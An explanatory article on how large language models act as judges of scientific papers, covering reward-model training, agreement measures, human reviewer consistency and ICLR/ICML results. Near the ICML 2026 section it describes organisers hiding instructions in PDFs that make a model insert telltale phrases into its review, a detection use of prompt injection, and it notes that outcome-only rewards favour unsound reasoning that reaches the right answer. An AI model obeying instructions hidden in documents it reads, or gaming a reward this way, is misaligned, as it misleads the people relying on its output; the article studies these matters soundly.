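# How well large language models judge scientific papers, compared with human reviewers and with trained reward models

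## Two ways to make a language model judge a paper

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can judge scientific papers by scoring a manuscript, picking the better of two papers, or writing the kind of report that a conference expects from an expert. Researchers build these judges in two ways. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from written instructions alone, with no training for the task. Much of the literature calls this LLM-as-a-judge. A trained judge is a language model, often a smaller one, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) have been adjusted on examples of people's verdicts so that it learns to predict them. The verdicts may be reviewers' ratings, scientists' choices between two papers, or the citations that papers later received.

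### Peer review and its public record

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review full-length papers much as journals do. One of the largest is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes how its reviews work. Three to five reviewers read each submission, and each writes a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. Each also scores soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence, and gives an overall rating. ICLR's guide for 2026 reviewers reduces the task to four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how much the result matters.

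For the overall rating, reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 in 2024 and 2025, and only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in 2026. On the 2026 scale, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. A judge that misses by one step at the threshold is off by one point on the old scale and by two on the new one, so average errors from different years are not directly comparable.

After the reviews come out, the authors reply (the rebuttal), and reviewers may change their scores. Kargaran and colleagues saved the 2025 scores before and after this stage and found that 75% did not change, 23% rose and 1% fell. Most of the changes happened near the acceptance line, and nearly a fifth of the papers that ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, normally shows only the final scores. A model that reads only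 the submitted manuscript is in the position of a reviewer before the rebuttal, so testing it against final scores compares it with reviewers who had more information.

An area chair, a more senior researcher, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Most accepted papers get a poster at the conference and a few get a talk. For the 2026 round, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews and 5,355 acceptances. The acceptance rate was 27.4% of valid submissions but 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, because authors withdrew some 5,000 papers before that point. The 2026 scores are unusual because the organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value. They did this, and brought in new area chairs, after a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview to expose the names of authors and reviewers and reports of threats and collusion followed.

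Few other venues could supply test data of this kind. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, distinguish three policies. The machine-learning conference ICML kept a closed policy until 2025, under which the public never sees the reviews. NeurIPS, another large conference, is partially open. It publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors agree. ICLR publishes everything, including rejected manuscripts. A test needs rejected papers because a judge that praises everything would look excellent on accepted ones. *Gen-Review* (2025), a dataset of machine-written reviews, draws on ICLR for this reason and covers eight years of the conference. Some benchmarks also include NeurIPS papers, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) does with the 2022 round, but the only rejected papers available there are those whose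 authors agreed to release them.

A new batch of papers every year also helps. The reviews are public, so a model's training text may include last year's papers and their outcomes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) therefore uses the 2026 round, whose September 2025 deadline fell after the training cut-off of both models it tests.

The record has its own biases. Kargaran and colleagues argue that it escapes survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the winners, and that seems right for papers that reached ICLR. But about 30% of the people Rao and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes refrain from submitting to fully open conferences, often for fear that a public rejection will count against the paper elsewhere. The record also covers only machine learning, so a judge that does well on it may do worse on chemistry or history. Finally, language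 models may have written some of the reviews treated as human. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and in 2026 it ran two detectors over all the reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as wholly machine-written.

### Judging from instructions

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, prompted GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to each review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. They told each model to act as an ICLR reviewer and pasted in most of the conference's step-by-step guide with its four questions. They asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, a rating from the six permitted numbers, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. They removed the decision from the PDFs and switched off web search so that no model could look up the answer. The 900 reviews cost about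 $300 in fees, or about 33 cents each.

Researchers choose almost every part of this set-up. The template in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) adds the area chairs' guide and the previous year's conference statistics, requires evidence from the paper such as a section title or figure number, and recommends 500 to 1,500 words. The statistics may matter more than they seem to, because if they include acceptance rates, they show the model roughly how rare a high score should be, which human reviewers learn from experience.

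How much of the paper the model is given matters more. Some researchers supply the full text, with or without the figures, while others supply only the title and abstract, which is far cheaper. A judge that sees only an abstract cannot check a proof or notice a missing experiment, so any skill it shows must come from the topic, the claims and how the authors present them.

The instructions can also ask for a comparison instead of a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known prompt of this type, written for judging chatbots. The model receives a question and two answers, briefly explains which is better, and ends with A, B or C, where C means a tie. The prompt includes a warning against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it, all of which can sway such judges. With two abstracts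 in place of the answers, the same prompt can compare papers. Lambert also mentions that a common way to get steadier ratings is to set the model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so users can switch to a better model the day it is released. Although a prompted model isn't trained specifically to judge papers, its general training data may well have included thousands of ICLR reviews, which are on the open web under a licence that permits reuse.

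### Training on people's verdicts

Many trained judges use a technique that comes from work on chatbots. Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they choose. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its output as the reward when they train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model can judge papers if it is trained on choices between papers instead of answers. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models.

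The commonest kind returns a single number. Its makers take a language model and attach a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one score, $r$. This is a scalar reward model. The training data contain choices and no scores, so the makers need a rule that connects the two, and nearly all of them use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B as

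$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model gives paper A a reward of 1.2 and paper B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the reviewer preferred A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the reviewer preferred B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the next weight update raises B's reward relative to A's. A model that gave every paper the same reward would have a loss of 0.69 on each pair.

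Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, and anyone who wants accept-or-reject decisions from a scalar reward model has to find a cut-off by testing it on papers whose decisions are known. The formula also assumes that all papers can be placed on a single scale of quality. If paper A beats paper B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Reviewers' preferences may not follow this pattern when they disagree about whether novelty or rigour counts for more.

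The plain loss also ignores the size of the gap between ratings, so a paper rated 8 against one rated 3 counts the same as a 6 against a 5. Lambert describes a variant from Meta's Llama 2 model that subtracts a margin, for instance the gap between the two ratings, from the difference in rewards before applying $\sigma$. With a margin of 3, the loss on the pair above, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, rises from 0.31 to about 2.13, and training pushes the scores further apart. Meta's team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as they scaled up. This doesn't settle whether a margin would help with reviewers' ratings, which are noisier than a simple choice might suggest.

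A generative reward model still generates text. Given two papers, it writes out its reasoning and then its verdict. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, Scientific Judge, using reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched a reference based on citation counts. For each pair of papers, the model writes a group of answers, each with its own reasoning and choice. An answer scores 1 if its choice matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

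If six answers in a group of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the final choice, not on the reasoning, so training favours any argument that tends to end in the right letter, whether or not the argument is sound.

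The remaining approach is imitation, in which the developer collects papers with their human-written reviews and trains the model to reproduce each review word by word from the paper. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Tong and colleagues note that earlier work on reviewers' feedback typically used this method. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez name OpenReviewer and DeepReview, both from 2025, among the specialised systems for writing reviews. Work on such systems also uses structured reasoning and retrieval of related literature.

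In fine-tuning, every word of the human review counts towards the loss, so if the review runs to several hundred words and the rating is a single number, nearly all of the training goes into the prose. The model is also trained only on examples to copy, whereas a reward model is trained on pairs that set a good verdict beside a bad one. A fine-tuned model might therefore learn to sound like a reviewer before it learns to rank papers like one, though this is a guess from the method and needs testing.

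### Words and training are separate matters

Some trained judges write their verdicts in words, as prompted judges do, rather than returning only a number. Scientific Judge, which Tong and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, writes out its reasons at length. The usual terms don't separate prompted judges from trained ones. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing, although he adds that some of these models have been trained specifically as judges. He then writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on the benchmarks. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the weaker judges trail because they write their verdicts or because most of them were never trained to judge.

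Comparing a scalar reward model with a prompted GPT has the same problem, because the two differ in both respects and usually in size too. Measuring the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it. That comparison still doesn't show whether the training was worthwhile, because a small model can improve a lot and only match a large general model that had no such training.

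Two questions apply to any of these judges. The first is how closely it agrees with people, given that reviewers often disagree with each other. The second is whether training for the task adds anything to what a strong general model can already do from instructions. Anyone answering the second has to name the general model and its date, because a trained judge that beat the best model of 2024 may not beat the best of 2026.

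## What agreement with human reviewers means, and how much of it is possible

Researchers measure agreement with human reviewers in several ways because a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. A judge can come within a point or two of every reviewer's score and still fail to tell good papers from bad ones. It can also rank papers in exactly the reviewers' order while scoring all of them far too high. To interpret an agreement figure, readers need to know which measure produced it and how well people do on the same measure.

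### Four measures and five papers

Closeness is one minus the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge that gives 7 where the reviewers gave 5 has a closeness of 0.8. Many researchers instead report the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference in points.

Rank correlation compares the order in which the judge and the reviewers put the papers, not the size of their scores. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

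AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares the judge's scores with the conference's decisions instead of with human scores. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. Pairwise accuracy is the share of paper pairs in which the judge prefers the paper that people preferred.

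Suppose five papers, A to E, have average human scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conference accepts D and E. A flat judge gives every paper the average, 5. A generous judge ranks the papers perfectly but scores each one two points above its human average. The last row shows a human reviewer who was not on the original panel.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Closeness | Rank correlation | AUROC | Pairwise accuracy |
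|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | | | |
| Flat judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.88 | undefined | 0.50 | 50% |
| Generous judge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Another reviewer | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 75% |

The flat judge does best of the three on closeness, but it gives every paper the same score, so its rank correlation is undefined. It gets 50% on pairs only because each tie counts as half right.

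The same thing happens in large samples when reviewers agree only weakly. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and two reviewers' scores for the same paper have a correlation of $r$, the difference between those two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The difference between one reviewer's score and that of a flat judge, which gives every paper the same score, has a standard deviation of $s$. The flat judge is therefore closer to a reviewer than a second reviewer is whenever $r$ is below 0.5, as it is in most estimates for machine-learning conferences.

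*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a closeness of 0.835 between human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers and 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC was only 0.71. If those reviewers correlated at 0.4 and their scores followed a bell curve, a flat judge would reach about 0.85 against single reviewers and about 0.88 against averages of three. Beating the human closeness is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the AUROC is more informative. Real judges do tend towards flat scoring. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that all three of their models used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did, a habit researchers call central tendency.

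Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, show that changing the prompt can bring one model's average rating much closer to the human average while hardly improving, or even worsening, its rank correlation with human ratings. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers under ten prompts. Under a prompt that left out the conference's guidance for area chairs, its ratings were on average 1.460 points above the human mean, with a mean absolute error of 1.577 and a rank correlation of 0.377. Adding that guidance, with an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut the average excess to 0.199 and the error to 0.942, but raised the rank correlation only to 0.387. Another prompt gave the model past score patterns and told it to lower its first rating by about a point, or by two for noticeable weaknesses. That brought its average rating to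 within 0.052 of the human average, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321.

The prompts mostly corrected a constant offset, which subtracting about a point and a half from every score would also have removed. Such rescaling, which Qin and colleagues also apply, can't change the order of the papers. To improve the rank correlation, the model has to use different features of the papers in its scoring, which is much harder to achieve by rewording the instructions.

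Rank correlation and AUROC don't change if a judge scores every paper two points too high, so a judge with a perfect AUROC could still recommend accepting every paper at the conference's usual threshold. AUROC also ignores the order within the accepted papers and within the rejected ones. Both measures depend on the sample, since a set of excellent and terrible papers is easier to sort than a set of borderline ones.

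### Chance on pairs depends on the scoring rule

A judge that sees each pair of papers once and guesses will be right 50% of the time. But the order of the papers can sway a prompted judge, so some researchers show every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the right paper both times. Under this rule, called position-swap consistency, guessing scores 25%, because two independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time. A judge that always answers "A" would score 50% without the swap if the better paper came first half of the time, but it scores 0% under this rule because it is wrong in one of the two orders for every pair.

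A judge that recognises the better paper in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest scores 70% on single presentations and 55% with swapping. If it answers "A" on the rest instead, it still scores 70% on single presentations but only 40% with swapping. A reader who took 50% as chance under both rules would call that 40% worse than a coin toss, although the judge still recognises the better paper in just as many pairs.

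Swapping the order can change a prompted judge's choice but not a scalar reward model's, because the reward model scores each text separately and then compares the scores. Its accuracy is therefore the same under both rules. Even a reward model that gave each text a random score would get 50% with swapping, because it would make the same choice in both orders. When a scalar reward model beats a prompted judge with swapping, part of the lead may come from consistency between orders rather than better judgement of papers.

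Ties also complicate the measurement of agreement. A prompted judge that rates each paper separately, in whole numbers, will often give both papers in a pair the same score. Researchers may drop such pairs, count them as half right, or count them as wrong. If ties count as wrong, a judge that gives most papers middling scores can fall below 50% agreement without ever preferring the worse paper.

### How far human reviewers agree

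In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the largest estimate of pairwise agreement, which they use as a yardstick for judges they trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas. They collected the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025, in fields from computer science to medicine and the social sciences. For two papers at the same conference, they compared the scores given by the reviewer in one position on each paper's list, say the first, and checked whether the same paper also scored higher with the reviewers in another position, say the second. They left out ties and repeated the comparison 1,000 times with positions drawn at random. The reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time.

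That is only 11 points above chance, but the method lowers the figure. The first reviewer of one paper is usually a different person from the first reviewer of the other, so a single comparison can involve four people. If a harsh reviewer gets the better paper and a lenient one gets the worse, the worse paper can score higher. Two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more often. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61.0% as a baseline that any reliable judge should exceed.

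Pairwise agreement and correlation are two views of the same thing. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers who correlate at $r$ will prefer the same paper with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An agreement of 61.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng report a rank correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 paper, or about 63% agreement. The formula is only approximate for real ratings, which take few values and often tie, but the two estimates are close.

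NeurIPS has twice measured how often two whole committees agree on the same papers. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

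The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the actual disagreement was about a third lower than chance would produce. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed even less on which papers were the best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special mention, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

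Plain accuracy is a poor way to score a judge. The committees agreed with each other on 77.0% of decisions. Since they accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, a judge that rejected every paper would have agreed with them on 77.3%. Accuracy on accept-or-reject decisions therefore has to be read alongside the sample's acceptance rate. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because a judge that gives every paper the same score gets 0.5 whatever the acceptance rate.

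Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed. So some of the disagreement comes from taste, some from chance on borderline papers, and some from errors that a more careful reader would have avoided.

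Authors in the experiment knew that they had two sets of reviews, and some focused on answering the more favourable set, which could have made the committees disagree more. But the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and 0.586 at the end, so the effect on scores was probably small.

### Why a judge can agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other

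Agreement between human reviewers is a useful reference for a judge, but it isn't the highest agreement a judge could reach. When two reviewers are compared, noise in both scores lowers their agreement. If a judge had no noise of its own, only the reviewer's score would be noisy.

Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of an underlying opinion that all competent reviewers share and a private error. If two reviewers correlate at 0.4, the shared opinion accounts for 40% of the variance in each score and the errors for 60%. A judge that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at

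$$\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63.$$

Averaging several reviewers cancels part of their errors. With $k$ reviewers who correlate at $r$, the perfect judge would correlate with their mean at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}},$$

which for three reviewers and $r = 0.4$ is $\sqrt{1.2/1.8}$, or about 0.82. On pairs, the arcsine formula turns 0.63 into an agreement of about 72% with a single reviewer, against 63% between two reviewers.

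Jiang and Ng's system searches for related work, scores a paper on seven aspects such as originality and soundness, and combines the scores into one rating using weights fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 papers. On 147 other papers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng take this to suggest that the system is approaching human-level performance. With so few papers, the true correlation could be between about 0.28 and 0.55. Even if 0.42 is accurate, the system agrees with a reviewer only about as well as another reviewer does, while a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion would reach 0.64.

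A judge can look better than a human reviewer simply because it is compared with the mean of several reviewers and the human with only one. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reviewer correlates at 0.40 with one colleague and at 0.52 with the mean of three, so a judge that scored 0.52 against that mean would be exactly as good as one reviewer. The opposite mistake is to compare a reviewer with an average that includes the reviewer's own score, which raises the human figure to 0.77 and makes the judge look worse. Qin and colleagues avoid both problems in their measure of disagreement, which compares the average distance between the model and each individual reviewer with the average distance between pairs of reviewers.

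Using the reviewers' mean rating rather than their median can also change the measured agreement. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, one model's ratings of 50 ICLR papers had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the mean and 0.51 with the median.

In an experiment on a task other than peer review, an automatic judge agreed with a group's majority label more than the group's members agreed with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and the judge labelled the same 168 images. The measure was weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Pairs of people averaged 0.531. The judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person and 0.729 against the majority label, which was higher than the score for any pair of people.

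The figures of 0.63 and 0.82 assume that reviewers share a single underlying opinion, are equally noisy, and make errors that are unrelated to each other and to the quality of the paper. They also assume that the papers are as varied as those on which the 0.4 was measured. If some reviewers instead favor theory and others favor experiments, part of the "noise" is predictable, and a judge that knew who the reviewer was could do better than 0.63.

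The NeurIPS data suggest that reviewers' errors are not fully independent. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the quality that all reviewers saw, the reviewer's strictness, and the reviewer's private opinion of the paper, with fitted variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With strictness removed, about half of the variation is shared, so two reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores. But each committee's score averages at least three reviewers, so if their private opinions were independent, the committees' scores would have correlated at about 0.75, three standard errors above the observed value.

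A likely reason is that reviewers of the same copy discussed the paper and influenced one another, so their agreement overstates how much reviewers would agree without that discussion. The correlation between separate committees avoids this problem. Its square root, 0.74 for 2014 and 0.76 for the first scores of 2021, estimates how well a perfect predictor could match one committee's average. A realistic upper limit for a judge tested against a panel's mean is therefore probably closer to 0.75 than to 0.82.

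The limit applies only to agreement. The "underlying opinion" contains whatever reviewers have in common, including shared prejudices. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees choosing papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly and be wrong. They also found that, among accepted papers, the 2014 scores had practically no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. A judge that predicted those scores perfectly would have been no better than the scores themselves at predicting the accepted papers' citations.

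### Reviewers' scores help to make the decision

Area chairs decide acceptance partly from the reviewers' scores, so AUROC against acceptance is not a fully independent test. Jiang and Ng report an AUROC of 0.84 for a single human score and 0.75 for their system, and they warn that the comparison favours the human for this reason.

The noise model can be used to estimate the size of the advantage. If a conference accepted the top third of papers by the mean of three reviews, and reviewers correlated at 0.4, one of the three reviewers would predict acceptance with an AUROC of about 0.87. An equally good reviewer who wasn't on the panel would have an AUROC of about 0.74. The whole gap arises because the first reviewer's score is part of the average. These numbers are rough, since area chairs do more than average scores, but they suggest that an outside human reviewer would achieve about 0.75.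 The nine-point gap between Jiang and Ng's system and the human score is therefore not evidence that the system judged papers less well.

Leaving the reviewer's score out of the average doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reviewer may have swayed colleagues in the discussion. The NeurIPS design allows a cleaner test, because a reviewer from one committee can be scored against the decision of the other, which never saw that review. The judge can be scored against the same decisions. But few conferences have reviewed papers twice.

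### Reviews that models wrote

A second weakness of the human reference is that a growing share of reviews are written partly or wholly by AI. The most quoted estimate for ICLR 2026 comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, ran a new detector on all the reviews from that round. The detector sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half.

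To check for false alarms, Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. It labelled none of them fully generated and about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%. However, the check comes from the detector's own maker, and it doesn't measure how the detector labels a reviewer's own notes after a model has heavily polished them, or how many generated reviews the detector missed.

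If the 21% of reviews written by models were spread evenly, about 60% of papers with four reviews would have at least one, and so would 38% of all pairs of supposedly human reviews. This could make a prompted judge look better or worse. The judge may agree unusually well with reviews from a similar model, which would make it look closer to people than it is. But models that agree with each other would also raise the apparent agreement between human reviewers, which is the standard the judge has to meet.

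Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting the model judge the papers as well as write the reviews. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but the scores could also be higher because reviewers who rely on a model are more lenient or review different papers.

Conference organisers can also choose to let language models influence reviews. In 2025, ICLR randomly selected about half of its reviews to receive a language model's suggestions for improvement. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews.

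A randomized experiment at ICML 2026 comes closer to showing whether models change the scores. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared a conservative policy, which banned language models from reviewing altogether, with a permissive one, which let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their text but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative one. They also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, and compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

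Scores and decisions hardly differed between the two policies. Papers under the conservative policy averaged 3.31 on a six-point scale and 27.0% were accepted, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% under the permissive policy. In the comparison of papers, reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. In the comparison of reviewers, they were slightly longer, but area chairs did not rate them better.

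This is not reassuring, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that made a model insert two telltale phrases into its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban and led ICML to reject 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's detector classed only 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, suggesting much wider use.

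The two groups thus differed by only 13 percentage points in how often a model contributed to the text, so any effect of such text on scores would appear at about an eighth of its real size. The comparison of reviewers put the difference in scores between −0.067 and 0.071 points. Multiplied by eight, that range allows an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is large on a six-point scale. If any use of a model counts, the survey's much larger gap, 22.5% against 91.5%, would limit the effect to about 0.1 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two policies doesn't change scores, but weak evidence about reviews written entirely by a model.

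Researchers who want human judgments that are less likely to involve an LLM can use reviews and decisions from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the training data of the models being tested may include those reviews and decisions.

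## How closely general-purpose models match reviewers' scores and decisions

Published results for prompted judges range from near-human agreement to weak correlation with reviewers. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, matched 81.8% of ICLR decisions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested other open-weight models and found correlations with reviewers' scores of at most 0.15. Two comparisons from the second half of 2026, which cover models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found results between these extremes.

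### Separating accepted papers from rejected ones

In their August 2026 comparison of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez matched papers by subject to keep a judge from doing fairly well simply by favouring fashionable topics. They started with the 224 ICLR 2026 papers chosen for talks (orals) and matched each with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar subject. To find the matches, they compared abstracts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The final sample had 100 papers of each kind. All three models' training data ended before the submission period, so the models are unlikely to have seen the papers.

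All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The median ratings from GPT and Claude were 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, the same as the medians of the human reviewers' average scores. Gemini's medians were 6 and 8. The tiny p-values are evidence that the ratings differ, but they don't measure how well the models separate the two groups.

The Mann–Whitney $U$ counts the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper scored higher, with ties counting half. Dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate accepted from rejected papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report a $U$ of 3,932 for GPT, 3,753 for Claude, 3,449.5 for Gemini and 4,580 for the human averages. They give the sample as 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, which would make 20,000 pairs, but that total is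 inconsistent with the reported p-values. With that many pairs, the human averages would separate the groups less well than any of the models, yet the human p-value is by far the smallest.

The statistics and p-values do fit a sample half that size, with 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which makes 5,000 pairs. If that is right, the AUROC is about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.92 for the human averages. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the test doesn't show which model is best.

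The human figure of 0.92 is inflated because these reviewers' scores helped determine the decisions, so the earlier estimate of 0.75 for an outside reviewer is a fairer target. Orals are also overrepresented, making up half of the accepted papers in this sample but only 4% of those ICLR accepted. Excluding them hardly changes the models' results. The p-values for posters against rejected papers imply an AUROC of about 0.78 for GPT, 0.73 for Claude and 0.68 for Gemini. The human figure falls further, to about 0.86, because reviewers had rated the orals well above the posters.

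In a larger test published in October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected ICLR 2026 papers at random from each of 21 subject areas, 504 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

The study gives no AUROC for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it gives Brier scores for both and for Claude. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability of acceptance and the outcome, counted as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The probabilities come from a curve that converts a model's rating into a probability of acceptance, tested on papers left out of the fitting. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.250. Claude scored 0.215, Gemini 0.238 and GPT 0.243.

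If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a Brier score of 0.215 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72, close to the 0.71 reported for Claude. The same conversion gives about 0.62 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. So GPT-5.5 seems to have sorted papers much less well than GPT-5.4 did in the other comparison, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts may explain it, since GPT-5.4 received most of ICLR's reviewing guide and its six permitted ratings, while GPT-5.5 received general conference instructions and a scale from 1 to 10. But the models and papers also differed, so the two results can't show how much the prompts mattered.

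### How ReviewerToo reached 81.8%

Sahu and colleagues obtained their reported accuracy with a much more elaborate system, which first searches for related papers and summarises them. It then has gpt-oss-120b review the manuscript under a series of personas, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour and an empiricist who looks at the experiments. The model also writes a rebuttal as the author. Finally, as a "metareviewer", it checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and makes a decision.

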